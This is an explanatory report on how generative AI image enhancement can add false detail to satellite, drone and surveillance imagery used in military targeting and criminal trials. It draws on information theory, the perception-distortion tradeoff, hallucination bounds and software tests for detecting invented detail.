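# AI-Enhanced Imagery in Military Targeting and Court Evidence: False Detail and Unwarranted Certainty

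## What image enhancement is and how enhanced pictures reach commanders and juries

Image enhancement is any processing meant to make a picture easier to read, from a change of brightness to a neural network that redraws a blurred face. Forensic examiners have enhanced photographs since the 1840s, according to Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*. The neural networks are new, and they use what they learned from large collections of other pictures to fill in detail that the camera never recorded. The result can pass for a better photograph. People who rely on such pictures, in war or in court, may become surer than the recording justifies. This manufactured certainty comes from the picture's added sharpness, not from anything the sensor recorded.

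### What a sensor records

A digital camera's sensor is a grid of millions of pixels. Each pixel is a photodiode that turns light into an electrical signal, and circuits on the same chip amplify the signal, correct some of the noise and output a number (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2024). A picture therefore begins as a table of numbers. Each number represents all the light that reached one pixel during the exposure, so everything in the part of the scene that pixel covers is combined into a single value.

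The usual measure of detail in pictures taken from above is ground sample distance, which Penn State's course page *Resolution* defines as the length on the ground of one side of a square pixel. At 30 cm, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 15 by 6 pixels, or 90 in total, and a person seen from directly overhead covers about two. At 10 m, the best resolution in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, the same car fills 8% of one pixel.

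Pixel size is only one of the limits. The lens blurs, haze scatters light, the camera or the subject moves during the exposure, and compression discards fine variation to save space. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case, the judge refused to admit an AI-enhanced phone video. The defence's own expert described the original as low in resolution with substantial motion blur, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. Detail too fine for the sensor is absent from the file rather than hidden in it. Pekel and Kayitakire (2025) stress this point in *AI Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery* to the European agencies that check farm subsidies from space.

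### Four families of processing

The families differ in where the output pixels come from.

**Brightness and contrast changes** compute each output pixel from the input pixel in the same place, regardless of its neighbours. If the rule is "double every value", 40 becomes 80. These changes add no information from outside the picture, but they can remove some that was in it. On the usual scale, which stops at 255, doubling turns both 130 and 200 into 255, so the difference between them is lost. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for US forensic examiners. Its *Image Processing Guidelines* include an example in which an adjustment brings out the shadows and highlights at the expense of the midtones. Edge sharpening, a related technique, exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels, including those introduced by compression.

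**Interpolation** enlarges a picture by using a fixed formula to calculate new pixels only from nearby pixels in the same picture. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) explains three common formulas. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of four neighbours, and bicubic interpolation combines sixteen, with closer pixels counting for more. Halfway between a black pixel (0) and a white one (255), the bilinear formula gives a mid-grey of about 128. That grey was not in the recording, but anyone who has the original and the formula can work out how it was produced. The scaling factor applies to each side of the picture, so a factor of 4 produces 16 pixels for every recorded one, and a factor of 10 produces 100.

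Interpolation can still mislead. Nearest neighbour gives a round tyre jagged edges, while bicubic makes it look round again. Yet for very small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hands, SWGDE leans towards nearest neighbour, partly because the visible blocks make it obvious how little the camera recorded. That seems right, because the smoother enlargement looks nicer but makes it easier to forget that the supposed weapon is only six pixels.

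**Multi-frame fusion** combines several slightly shifted recordings of one scene. It adds real information because each frame measures the scene again with the pixel grid in a slightly different position. Phones do this in their night modes, and PetaPixel's *Computational Photography* attributes the improvement to the larger amount of data captured. The weak point is aligning the frames. If a car moves between them and the software doesn't allow for it, the combined picture can show the car smeared or doubled.

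**Generative enhancement** uses a neural network that has learned which fine detail tends to go with which coarse pattern, typically from thousands of paired coarse and sharp pictures. Given a new coarse picture, the network produces fine detail that would be plausible there, which Pekel and Kayitakire call "informed guessing". Super-resolution is any enhancement that outputs more pixels than the input had, but in recent work the term usually refers to generative enhancement.

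Enlarging an image by a factor of 4 in each direction produces sixteen pixels for each measurement the sensor took. The average of those pixels should match the measurement, but the rest comes from the network's prior. A prior is what a model or a person would predict before seeing this particular picture. The filled-in detail may be correct, or it may be false detail (many papers say "hallucination"), meaning content that was not in the scene, or a real feature altered or removed. Telling the two apart requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what the scene contained, such as a much sharper photograph of the same place at the same moment. Unlike interpolation, the same AI tool can also produce different results from the same video, depending on settings and random numbers, as Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* (2026) warns defence lawyers.

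Some suppliers dispute this description of their products. Airbus sells 15 cm satellite pictures that it makes from 30 cm originals. On its product page, *Better visual rendering for satellite imagery*, it calls the model "non-generative" and the results "artefact-free" because, it says, the software restores features already present. Airbus also says that it trained the model on an extensive set of aerial pictures. Doubling each side gives four output pixels per measurement, and anything the model adds beyond a fixed formula has to come from those aerial pictures, so it belongs in the generative family. Airbus has a better point when it stresses the small scaling factor, which leaves the network less to fill in.

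### From sensor to commander

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting and interpreting imagery and other data. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the US process as including collection, processing and exploitation, analysis, and dissemination to commanders.

Suppose a drone films a vehicle on a road. A UK Ministry of Defence (2023) doctrine note on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) divides the work that follows into processing (turning sensor data into a usable form), exploitation (identifying objects and events, and attaching a level of confidence) and dissemination. An analyst watches the footage, judges the vehicle to be a military lorry and reports it. A commander reads the report and decides whether to strike. American analysts still interpret most footage and images by eye and answer personally for their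 judgments, according to *Sensing the Threat* by Pierson (2026), who directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps.

Before a strike, the commander needs positive identification, a military requirement to establish to a stated standard that an object is a lawful target. This requirement creates demand for fine detail. Pierson notes that general analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting can require distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90.

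Enhancement can enter this route before the analyst sees the picture. The UK note describes "edge" processing, which normally runs automatically inside the sensor or the aircraft that carries it. A supplier can also sharpen a picture before delivery. Airbus advertises its 15 cm product for "more confident decision-making", and Vantor's *Seeing the World With Complete Clarity at 15 cm HD Resolution* (2020) describes a similar product for analysts, made with "a complex mathematical model", which could mean either interpolation or a neural network. The analyst can sharpen the picture again at the desk, and so can whoever prepares the briefing slides. Sometimes the picture goes to software next, and Airbus also markets its pictures for automated object detection. These examples show where generative enhancement could enter the process and that people who use the picture later might not notice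 it, but they don't establish that any force has used it to choose a target.

A note such as "sharpened by software" could be attached to the image file, but often only a description of the image is passed on. US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine on geospatial intelligence gives analysts at most 24 hours for the first reading of urgent new imagery, and in the fastest cases they report what they see in live video by text chat. Someone who reads "military lorry, northbound" in the chat can't tell whether the video was enhanced unless the analyst says so. Storyboards and written reports have the same weakness.

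The UK note favours replacing such documents with small structured data objects that record the thing observed, its links to other things and the analyst's comments. These might preserve the label better than a slide does, if someone defines a field for it. The note also requires disseminated information to be traceable to its source and to accurately reflect what the sensor observed. An analyst who does not know that the supplier's picture was partly synthetic will find it hard to meet the second requirement.

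Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that NGA already labels products that no person has touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a matrix to show whether a machine did the exploitation or the dissemination. Sharpening happens earlier, during processing, and the label would not obviously apply to an ordinary report by a human analyst who worked from a sharpened picture. NGA has not released the full text, so the label may cover more than the agency's director at the time described.

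### From camera to jury

In a civilian case, a shop's camera films a robbery, the police collect the recording, and a technician exports it and perhaps enlarges a face. An expert witness explains the processing and gives an opinion on the content. The judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the jury may see the evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. In US federal courts, the side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's methods are reliable and were reliably applied to the case. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) lays out this test for examiners.

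Video evidence is routinely processed without anyone choosing to process it. According to SWGDE, exporting footage from a recorder's own player can resize it, a messaging service can resize it without notice, and the courtroom screen will often interpolate it again to fill the display. Most of these changes are ordinary interpolation and probably harmless, but they mean that "unprocessed" video is rarer than a juror might suppose. Deliberate enhancement by a forensic technician is better documented. Guidance tells examiners to preserve the original, record what they did, and have before-and-after versions ready for the court. SWGDE also cautions that with machine-learning enlargement, an examiner may struggle to establish which steps the software applied and to repeat them.

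The label is most at risk during the investigation, before any of this. An officer could run a blurred face through a generative tool, search a face-recognition database with the output, get a name and build the case from it. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column for defence lawyers, Resch argues that the most dangerous AI evidence can be a processing step like this, which the police report omits and the prosecutor never discloses. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) states that there is no known research on how common this is. It advises examiners to judge any possible match against the original image alone. This is sensible but may not be enough, because the search selected the candidates for their resemblance to the generated face.

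International criminal courts may be more lenient about a missing label. Faliq notes in *From Space to the Courtroom* that under the Leiden Guidelines, a reference work on digital evidence for those courts, a satellite image does not automatically carry less weight because no one has explained how it was produced. The guidelines draw on case law from before AI enhancement.

### Enhancement and fabrication

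Fabrication is making or altering a picture to deceive. Enhancement, which SWGDE defines as a deliberate alteration, is meant to improve how the picture looks or to bring out information that is hard to see. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* treats it as a legitimate aid to an expert's conclusions, and for most of the history of forensic photography it has been one. The person who enhances a picture usually believes in the result. On the Airbus page, an imagery analyst at one client firm is satisfied that the sharpening neither adds nor removes information, while a sales manager at another praises its ability to extract finer details. Both are presumably sincere, but it is hard to see how both can be strictly correct.

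Several safeguards work best against liars, so they are less useful when the technician who enhanced a picture is sincere. Image authentication checks whether a picture is real or manipulated and which device recorded it. For an enhanced picture, it may confirm that a real camera recorded a real scene and detect software processing that the technician had already declared. Cross-examination will reveal no motive to deceive, and the technician can sincerely deny inventing anything because any false detail came from the network.

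### The claim in four links

For manufactured certainty to end in a wrongful strike or conviction because of false detail, four things have to happen:

1. The tool adds false detail.
2. The viewer trusts the picture more than the recording warrants.
3. The viewer's decision changes as a result.
4. No check catches the error in time.

The chance of harm from a given picture is then the product $P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1,2,3)$, where each factor assumes that the earlier links held. If every factor were one half (an illustrative value), harm would follow one time in sixteen. So even overwhelming evidence that networks invent detail leaves most of the claim unproven. The list also simplifies how the links relate, because a viewer can be surer than the recording warrants even when the added detail is correct, and will probably be just as sure the next time.

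Theory and software tests can provide evidence about false detail. In a software test, the tester degrades a sharp picture, runs the tool on the degraded copy and compares the output with the original. The tester can then count the features that the tool invented and those missing from its output. Because the test has no human participants, it doesn't measure how much people trust the output.

A direct test of how enhancement affects trust would have people judge the same scenes with and without it and report how sure they are. The test would also need to measure accuracy, because greater confidence is justified if accuracy rises with it. Psychologists have studied decision aids for longer. These are systems that give a person a recommendation, such as "hostile aircraft". People show automation bias when they follow a machine's output despite available evidence that should have led them to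 reject it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that this bias produces errors of omission, where people miss what the aid missed, and errors of commission, where they act on the aid's mistake. An enhanced picture could plausibly cause both, if viewers miss a rifle that the network smoothed away or act on one that it added. But a picture does not give a recommendation, and viewers may not think of it as a machine's output, so they could be either less deferential to it or less wary of it than they are with a decision aid.

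Evidence on whether enhanced pictures change decisions comes from mock-jury experiments and from case reports of real investigations and air strikes. Case reports have the advantage of real stakes, but they can seldom show what the commander or detective would have done without the picture. For example, a commander who also had a radio intercept might have ordered the strike anyway.

Court rulings, rules of evidence and military doctrine show which checks exist on paper. Case reports also help show whether people carry them out, but these reports are biased because the public mostly learns of errors that somebody eventually caught.

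## Theory: why enhancement cannot recover detail the sensor did not record

Engineers who restore images usually write the recording as

$$y = Ax + n$$

Here $x$ is the scene, as a list of the brightness values that a perfect camera would have captured. $A$ is the blurring and sampling in the real camera, $n$ is noise, and $y$ is the file. Enhancement estimates $x$ from $y$. The same equation covers super-resolution, denoising and deblurring, as *Bridging data-driven priors via the score function for posterior sampling* (2026) sets out.

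The obstacle is $A$, which can map different scenes to the same measurements. Suppose two neighbouring points in the scene have brightness $a$ and $b$, and a single camera pixel covers both. Without noise, the camera records their average, $(a+b)/2$. If the recorded value is 100, the two points may have been 100 and 100, 0 and 200, or 200 and 0. If brightness values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, 201 pairs fit. If noise can shift the reading by up to 2 in either direction, 1,809 pairs fit. At a scaling factor of 4 in each direction, each measurement is the average of 16 values, and there are 15 independent ways to change those values without changing their average. The null space of $A$ is the set of all changes to the scene that leave the measurements the same.

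So the prior determines which of the scenes that fit the file equally well the method produces. Older methods used an explicit prior, such as a formula that favours smooth surfaces. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) points out, for scanner images, that a neural network's prior is set implicitly by its training pictures and design. Nobody can simply read and check an implicit prior as they could a formula.

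### Processing adds no information about the scene

Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the scene, $Y$ the recording and $\hat{X}$ the enhanced picture, then

$$I(X;Y) \ge I(X;\hat{X})$$

An enhanced picture contains at most as much information about the scene as the recording did. Two scenes that produce the same file also produce the same enhanced picture, so nothing in that picture can depend on which of the two was in front of the camera. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives this limit for any deterministic processing and notes that it extends to processing with a random element, which includes the many generative tools that use random numbers.

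In everyday language, an enhancement tool does create something. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains this by distinguishing information in general from information about an earlier stage in the chain. If a network uses random numbers to draw a door handle, the handle is new information, but it is information about the random numbers.

The millions of pictures in the training set provide information about scenes in general. They can show that lorries have wheels, but not whether this lorry has a spare one on its left side. The inequality assumes that the enhanced picture is connected to the scene only through the recording. That assumption fails if the training set includes a sharp photograph of the same place. The network might then reproduce a real building from that photograph, but it could not reproduce a vehicle that arrived after the training pictures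 were taken.

A version of the result applies to decisions between two options, such as whether a vehicle is a lorry or a missile launcher. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that for any such choice, the best possible decision-maker working from the original image makes no more errors than the best possible one working from a processed version. This guarantee may not hold for real analysts, because none of them is the best possible decision-maker.

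### What realism costs in accuracy

Suppose we know that one of the two points under one camera pixel is black (0) and the other is bright (200), and each is equally likely to be the bright one. The file holds 100 in both cases. What should the software show for the left-hand point?

The software could show the blurred answer, 100. This is off by 100 whether the true value is 0 or 200, so the squared error is always $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and no other answer has a lower average squared error. But no real scene has that grey there, and a viewer can see that detail is missing. Alternatively, the software could pick 0 or 200 at random. The result always looks real, but half the time it is off by 200, with a squared error of 40,000, so the mean squared error is 20,000. This is twice the error of the blurred answer, and the viewer can no longer see that detail is missing.

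Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored picture and the true scene. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, is how closely the statistical distribution of the software's outputs matches that of real pictures. If the two distributions match, even an ideal judge can do no better than chance at telling restored pictures from real ones. Realism in this sense does not depend on the particular scene, so software that ignored its input and returned a random genuine photograph would get a perfect score.

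Their central object is a function giving the smallest departure from realism that any method can achieve at a permitted level of distortion:

$$P(D) = \min\; d(\text{real pictures},\ \text{restored pictures}) \quad \text{over all methods whose average } \Delta \text{ is at most } D$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the difference between two pictures and $d$ the difference between two distributions. The theorem is that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ rises. For the usual choices of $d$, $P(D)$ is also convex, so a method that is already very realistic can gain a little more realism only by giving up a lot of accuracy. The theorem applies to any recording from which nobody could work out the scene without error. It needs no assumption about $\Delta$, so a better measure of accuracy may soften the trade-off but does not remove it.

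Under a second theorem, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. The black-or-bright pixel reaches that limit, with its error rising from 10,000 to 20,000. In most cases the increase is smaller. If brightness and noise both follow a bell curve with variance 1, the minimum squared error is 0.5 and the least error compatible with perfect realism is about 0.586, or 17% more.

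The sharper of two products can also be the more accurate, because the trade-off between accuracy and realism constrains only methods that are already near the limit. A mediocre tool can improve in both. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution programs at a scaling factor of 4, none combined the lowest error with the highest realism. The most realistic programs had root-mean-square errors nearly 1.4 times those of the most accurate, or nearly twice the squared error. Squared error is also a crude guide to what matters in a strike or a trial, because a badly drawn patch of gravel can add as much to it as an invented rifle.

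Later work extends the framework to compression. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off between file size, accuracy and realism. Making heavily compressed video look realistic may therefore reduce its accuracy even before anyone enhances it.

### Twice the inherent uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a theorem about uncertainty, and it is easy to confuse with the squared-error result. Their measure is entropy power, which describes how spread out a random quantity is. For a bell curve it equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power that the scene still has for someone who knows the recording:

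$$N(X|Y) = \frac{\exp(2h/k)}{2\pi e}$$

Here $k$ is the number of values in the picture, and $h$ is the entropy of the scene given the recording. The uncertainty of a restoration is the entropy power of its error, $\hat{X} - X$, also given the recording. Realism is now stricter than before, because the outputs for each recording must follow the same distribution as the scenes that could have produced it.

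The theorem is that perfect realism entails an uncertainty of at least $2N(X|Y)$, twice the inherent uncertainty. This follows because a perfectly realistic restored picture and the true scene are two independent draws from the same distribution. By a classical inequality, the entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers, which is $N(X|Y) + N(X|Y)$. As realism declines, the lower bound falls towards $N(X|Y)$.

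| | Blau and Michaeli | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect realism | All outputs together follow the distribution of real pictures | For every recording, outputs follow the distribution of scenes that fit it |
| Quantity with the factor of two | Mean squared error | Entropy power of the error |
| Bound at perfect realism | Need not exceed twice the minimum | At least twice the inherent uncertainty |
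| Assumptions | Scene not exactly recoverable | Scene not exactly recoverable; continuous probability densities |

The bell-curve case shows how the two results differ. Rescaling the noisy reading is enough to satisfy the looser definition of realism, and gives a squared error of 0.586, compared with a minimum of 0.5. To satisfy the stricter definition, the software has to draw at random from the scenes that fit, which doubles the uncertainty from 0.5 to 1. The black-or-bright pixel illustrates only the squared-error result, because the entropy theorem requires a continuous density and the pixel has only two possible values.

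Software that always returns the same picture for the same file adds no randomness, so the entropy power of its error equals the inherent uncertainty, however wrong the picture is. Such software also gets the worst possible realism score under the stricter definition, even if no viewer could tell its pictures from photographs. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for tools whose output varies from run to run.

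Criminal Legal News interprets the theorem more loosely, telling defence lawyers that models necessarily become more uncertain about the true scene as their pictures become more photorealistic. The theorem concerns the lowest uncertainty any method could achieve at a given level of realism. A lawyer could fairly cite it against a claim that a tool is both perfectly realistic and as certain as the recording permits, but it is not evidence that a particular exhibit contains false detail. "Twice the uncertainty" refers to twice the entropy power, which for bell-curve errors makes a typical error about 1.4 times as large. It does not mean twice as many mistakes.

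Cohen and colleagues also tested super-resolution programs and found none that combined low uncertainty with high realism. The entropy of whole pictures is too hard to estimate, so they used an upper bound calculated from how the errors vary together, and they measured realism with general picture-quality scores. The results are therefore consistent with the theorem but do not directly test it.

### How large a false detail can be

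Both results are about averages over many pictures, but an analyst or a juror usually has only one. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) define the feasible set as all the realistic scenes that could have produced a single recording, given a limit on the noise. The set's diameter is the largest difference between any two of these scenes, using a measure suited to the task, such as the brightness difference within one small region. For the black-or-bright pixel, the feasible set has two members and the diameter is 200.

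Several of their results require the tool to be consistent, meaning that blurring its output again reproduces the recording to within the noise. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the detail in the output is real. Iagaru and colleagues show that a consistent tool can still invent details, provided that adding them to the scene would change the recording by no more than twice the noise limit. The test therefore catches only false detail that contradicts the recording.

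If a tool is consistent and always produces realistic pictures, its false details can be no larger than the diameter. Any tool's worst-case error over the scenes that fit is at least half the diameter, which for the pixel is 100. A tool that is realistic, consistent and gives nearly the same answer each time must produce false detail for at least one of those scenes. The theorem covers every size of false detail below half the diameter. More training cannot remove this limit. That requires changing the problem itself, such as by using a better sensor or reducing noise.

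One of the theorems is that accuracy on some scenes forces errors on others. Suppose a tool reliably restores the launch tube on launchers whose tubes left no trace above the noise. It will then also add a tube to any lorry whose recording is the same to within the noise. A developer who demonstrates the tool only on launchers will see excellent results and miss these errors.

These theorems do not apply to two kinds of tool: those that return the grey answer, which is not realistic, and those that return several different pictures for the same recording. The second kind seems more useful to an analyst, because seeing a lorry and a launcher side by side would make the ambiguity obvious, although a briefing slide usually has room for only one picture.

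To illustrate the role of noise, Iagaru and colleagues trained three copies of a network to enlarge small pictures of handwritten digits, leaving 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training set. The copy trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the kinds left out of training. No two digits in the collection shrank to the same small picture, so each small picture matched only one original. The copies trained with noise produced false digits, and more of them at the higher noise level, where one 4 came out as a 9. The noise was slight compared with the pictures, but it was about as large as the difference between the most similar small digits.

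The same paper offers two ways to assess a picture without ground truth:

- **Search for rival scenes.** Take a large collection of genuine sharp pictures, apply the camera's blur to each, keep those that match the recording to within the noise, and look at the two that differ most. Half the difference between them is a minimum worst-case error for any tool.
- **Paste in a rival detail.** Choose a feature to question, such as a building that the tool may have invented, and find a substitute, such as bare ground. Strip out the part of the change that the recording would have registered, paste in the rest and blend the edges. If the result looks realistic and means something different, the recording cannot settle which version is true. If it looks wrong, the recording does constrain that feature, and the user can trust it more.

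Finding two rivals establishes the ambiguity, but failing to find any is only weak evidence against it, because a finite collection can only underestimate the diameter. The search found no usable pair among more than 16,500 brain-scan slices, though it did work on small patches of Sentinel-2 satellite images. Pasting worked on the brain scans when the researchers added a pineal cyst to one of them. The cyst left the measurements almost unchanged, and the network they were testing did not show it. They could not hide a mass from another patient's scan in the same way, because part of it would have registered in the measurements.

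Pasting works only if $A$ is linear and known. A satellite operator who has calibrated the optics might know $A$, but it seems unlikely that anyone would know it for a phone video that a messaging service has recompressed. Someone also has to judge whether the altered picture looks realistic, which brings back some of the subjectivity the mathematics was meant to avoid.

### Counting the prior twice

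None of this involves a viewer yet. Suppose an analyst believes, before looking at the picture, that 10% of the long vehicles at a certain kind of site are missile launchers and the rest are lorries. The blurred picture shows a shape that launchers produce three times as often as lorries do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

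$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}$$

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. The analyst then runs the picture through a generative tool, and a crisp launch tube appears. A picture this clear, the analyst reasons, is thirty times as likely to come from a launcher as from a lorry. The sum becomes

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 30 = \frac{10}{3}$$

which is a probability of 77%. No sensor has measured anything new.

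Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers and the other 900 are lorries. In the sensor's image, 60 of the launchers and 180 of the lorries produce the same blurred shape, so a launcher is still three times as likely as a lorry to produce it. If the network turns all 240 shapes into crisp launchers, 60 of them, or 25%, are real. An analyst who believes that each crisp launcher has a 77% chance of being real would expect about 185. If the network instead draws a launcher for a random quarter of the shapes, about 15 of the 60 crisp launchers are real, which is again 25%.

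The thirty-to-one figure may be sound for a real, sharp photograph, and the analyst probably learned it from such photographs. In the generated picture, the extra factor of ten comes from the network's prior. The calculation therefore counts expectations about launchers twice, first as the analyst's 10% and then as a launch tube that looks like evidence.

### When enhancement does help

**More frames are more measurements.** The data processing inequality limits what software can extract from a given recording, but multi-frame fusion adds to the recording. Suppose each point in a scene is either 0 or 200, and a pixel that averages the left and right points reads 100. The camera then shifts by one point, so the pixel averages the right point and its next neighbour. If it now reads 200, the two readings together establish that the right point is 200 and the left point is 0. In the terms of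 Iagaru and colleagues, the extra frame has changed the problem and shrunk the feasible set. If the new reading were 100, the left point would be as uncertain as before, so extra frames help only when they rule out some of the possible scenes. Some video tools may also combine fusion with generative filling, and the viewer then cannot tell which details were recorded and which were generated.

**An accurate prior is often right.** The pixel example assumed equal odds, which is a hard case. If the left point is bright 95% of the time, software that always shows 200 is wrong only 5% of the time. Its mean squared error is 2,000, against 1,900 for the best blurred answer, which seems a small increase in error for a sharp picture. This is a strong argument for enhancing ordinary scenes, and it explains why these tools can look so impressive.

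It is weaker when the unusual case is the one that matters. All the errors in this example fall on the dark points, so if the bright points were lorries and the dark ones ambulances, the software would erase every ambulance. Blau and Michaeli show something similar with a prior that was exactly right. They restored noisy digits from a collection in which one picture in eleven was blank, using a method that always picks the most probable picture. As the noise rose, the method returned more and more blanks. The same blank picture appeared thousands of times in the collection and each digit picture only once, so the blank became the most probable answer even though most of the originals contained a digit.

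The prior may also be wrong for the place. A network trained on pictures of military parades, where perhaps half of the long vehicles are launchers, would in effect start from a prior of 50%. Given the same three-to-one evidence, it would reach 75%, whereas the analyst should reach 25%. Such errors can be hard to find. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) makes this argument about priors learned from the output of earlier reconstruction software.

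**A clearer picture can help people use information that is already there.** This seems the best reply. The data processing inequality compares ideal observers, and people are not ideal. Brightening a dark doorway, for example, can let a juror see the figure in it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) says that processing can reduce the effect of noise and improve visualisations but cannot create information "out of thin air". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone who intercepts it has all the information in principle but can use none of it until a computer decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what such observers can learn from data.

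Turgeman and Tirer studied this in software, using a classifier that learns from examples and approaches the ideal as the examples accumulate. They proved that, with equal numbers of examples from each of two classes, there is always some processing that lowers the classifier's approximate error rate. In one simulation with 10,000 examples, the processing cut errors by about 6%. The gain shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Removing noise from small photographs also helped a standard neural network classify them.

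This result may not carry over to a human analyst using a generative tool. The noise-removal network in that experiment was trained to minimize squared error, not to produce realistic-looking images. More importantly, the researchers trained the classifier on processed pictures with the correct labels, so it could learn to adjust for the mistakes the processing made. An analyst who seldom learns what was really on the ground has little chance to make the same adjustment, even after years of looking at sharpened pictures.

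These theorems do not predict how often enhancement goes wrong in practice. They would hold whether a tool misdrew one vehicle in ten thousand or every second vehicle. The error rate depends on how many important scenes look alike to the sensor and on how well the prior suits them, so it has to be measured. The equations also do not predict whether people will be misled. The analyst who reached 77% is hypothetical, and a real analyst might distrust the crisp launch tube and ask for the original image.

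## Software tests: false detail in satellite and drone images

Testers can measure an enhancement tool's error rate only on scenes whose contents are already known. They get these scenes in two ways, and neither provides an entirely fair test of the tool.

A simple way to test an enhancement tool is to degrade a sharp image and see how well the tool restores it. The output and the original line up pixel for pixel, so any difference between them comes from the tool. But artificial blur is more regular than a real sensor's, and developers often train the tool on the same artificial blur, so the results tend to overstate how well it works on real images. Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Pretty Pictures* that shrunken copies of an image may not match the colours that a coarser satellite records.

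The expensive way to test an enhancement tool is to pair pictures of the same place from two sensors. Retnanto and colleagues matched free Sentinel-2 pictures of Hanoi with sharp commercial ones from the Pléiades Neo satellites. The haze and noise in the Sentinel-2 pictures are real, but the two pictures in a pair can be up to two years apart. If a house is built after the Sentinel-2 picture and before the sharp one, a tool that correctly leaves it out is marked down for missing it.

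### Why the usual scores miss false detail

The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates the mean squared error (MSE) on a scale where higher is better:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Suppose a tool adds a vehicle, 15 pixels by 6, to an empty road in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. If each of those 90 pixels is off by 100 and the rest of the picture is perfect, the squared errors add up to 900,000. Averaged over all 262,144 pixels, that gives a mean squared error of 3.4 and a PSNR of 42.8. Suppose a second tool leaves the road empty but is off by 5 at every pixel, which few people would notice. Its mean squared error would be 25 and its PSNR 34.2, so the picture with the false vehicle would score much better.

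Measuring error only within one small region, as Iagaru and colleagues do, avoids this if the tester knows where to look.

Among the more sophisticated standard scores, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. But both still average over the whole picture, so a small error can likewise have little effect on the score.

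Testing how badly these scores do requires many images with false detail in known places. People don't mark false detail very consistently. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark it in 50 images, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So Kim and colleagues planted the false detail themselves, in brain scans.

HalluGen uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Normally each step also adjusts the picture to agree more closely with the recording. HalluGen picks one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels across, and changes that adjustment inside them. In one version of the scan, it pushes the patches away from the recording. In another, it keeps them in agreement with the recording but pushes them away from the true picture, so no check against the recording can expose the change.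 The researchers made both versions, plus a clean one, for each of 1,450 scans. Two experts who tried to tell the doctored pictures from the clean ones were right 50.5% of the time.

A useful score should rank a doctored picture below a clean one, which random guessing would do half the time. PSNR ranked them correctly 59% of the time when the false detail contradicted the recording and 51% when it agreed. LPIPS was correct 51% and 50% of the time, respectively. A multi-scale version of SSIM was correct 79% of the time on the contradictory patches but only 21% on those that agreed with the recording, where it usually rated the doctored picture higher.

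### Scores designed to find it

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, SHAFE, around the averaging problem. It blurs both pictures slightly, so that sharpness alone earns nothing, and uses a neural network to measure how different they are in each patch. Then it takes a weighted average in which the worst patches count for far more:

$$\text{SHAFE} = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

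Here $\delta_i$ is the difference in patch $i$, and $\tau$ controls how much more the worst patches count. If 99 patches differ by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9, a plain average gives 0.108, barely above the 0.1 for a picture with no bad patch. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bad patch gets 97% of the weight and the score is 0.87.

SHAFE ranked the planted pictures correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the network inside it. On 300 hand-labelled outputs from real enhancement programs, its best version reached 79%, compared with 58% for the best standard score. Those labels are a weak point because the experts agreed so little, although it is probably easier to say whether a picture contains false detail than to mark where it is.

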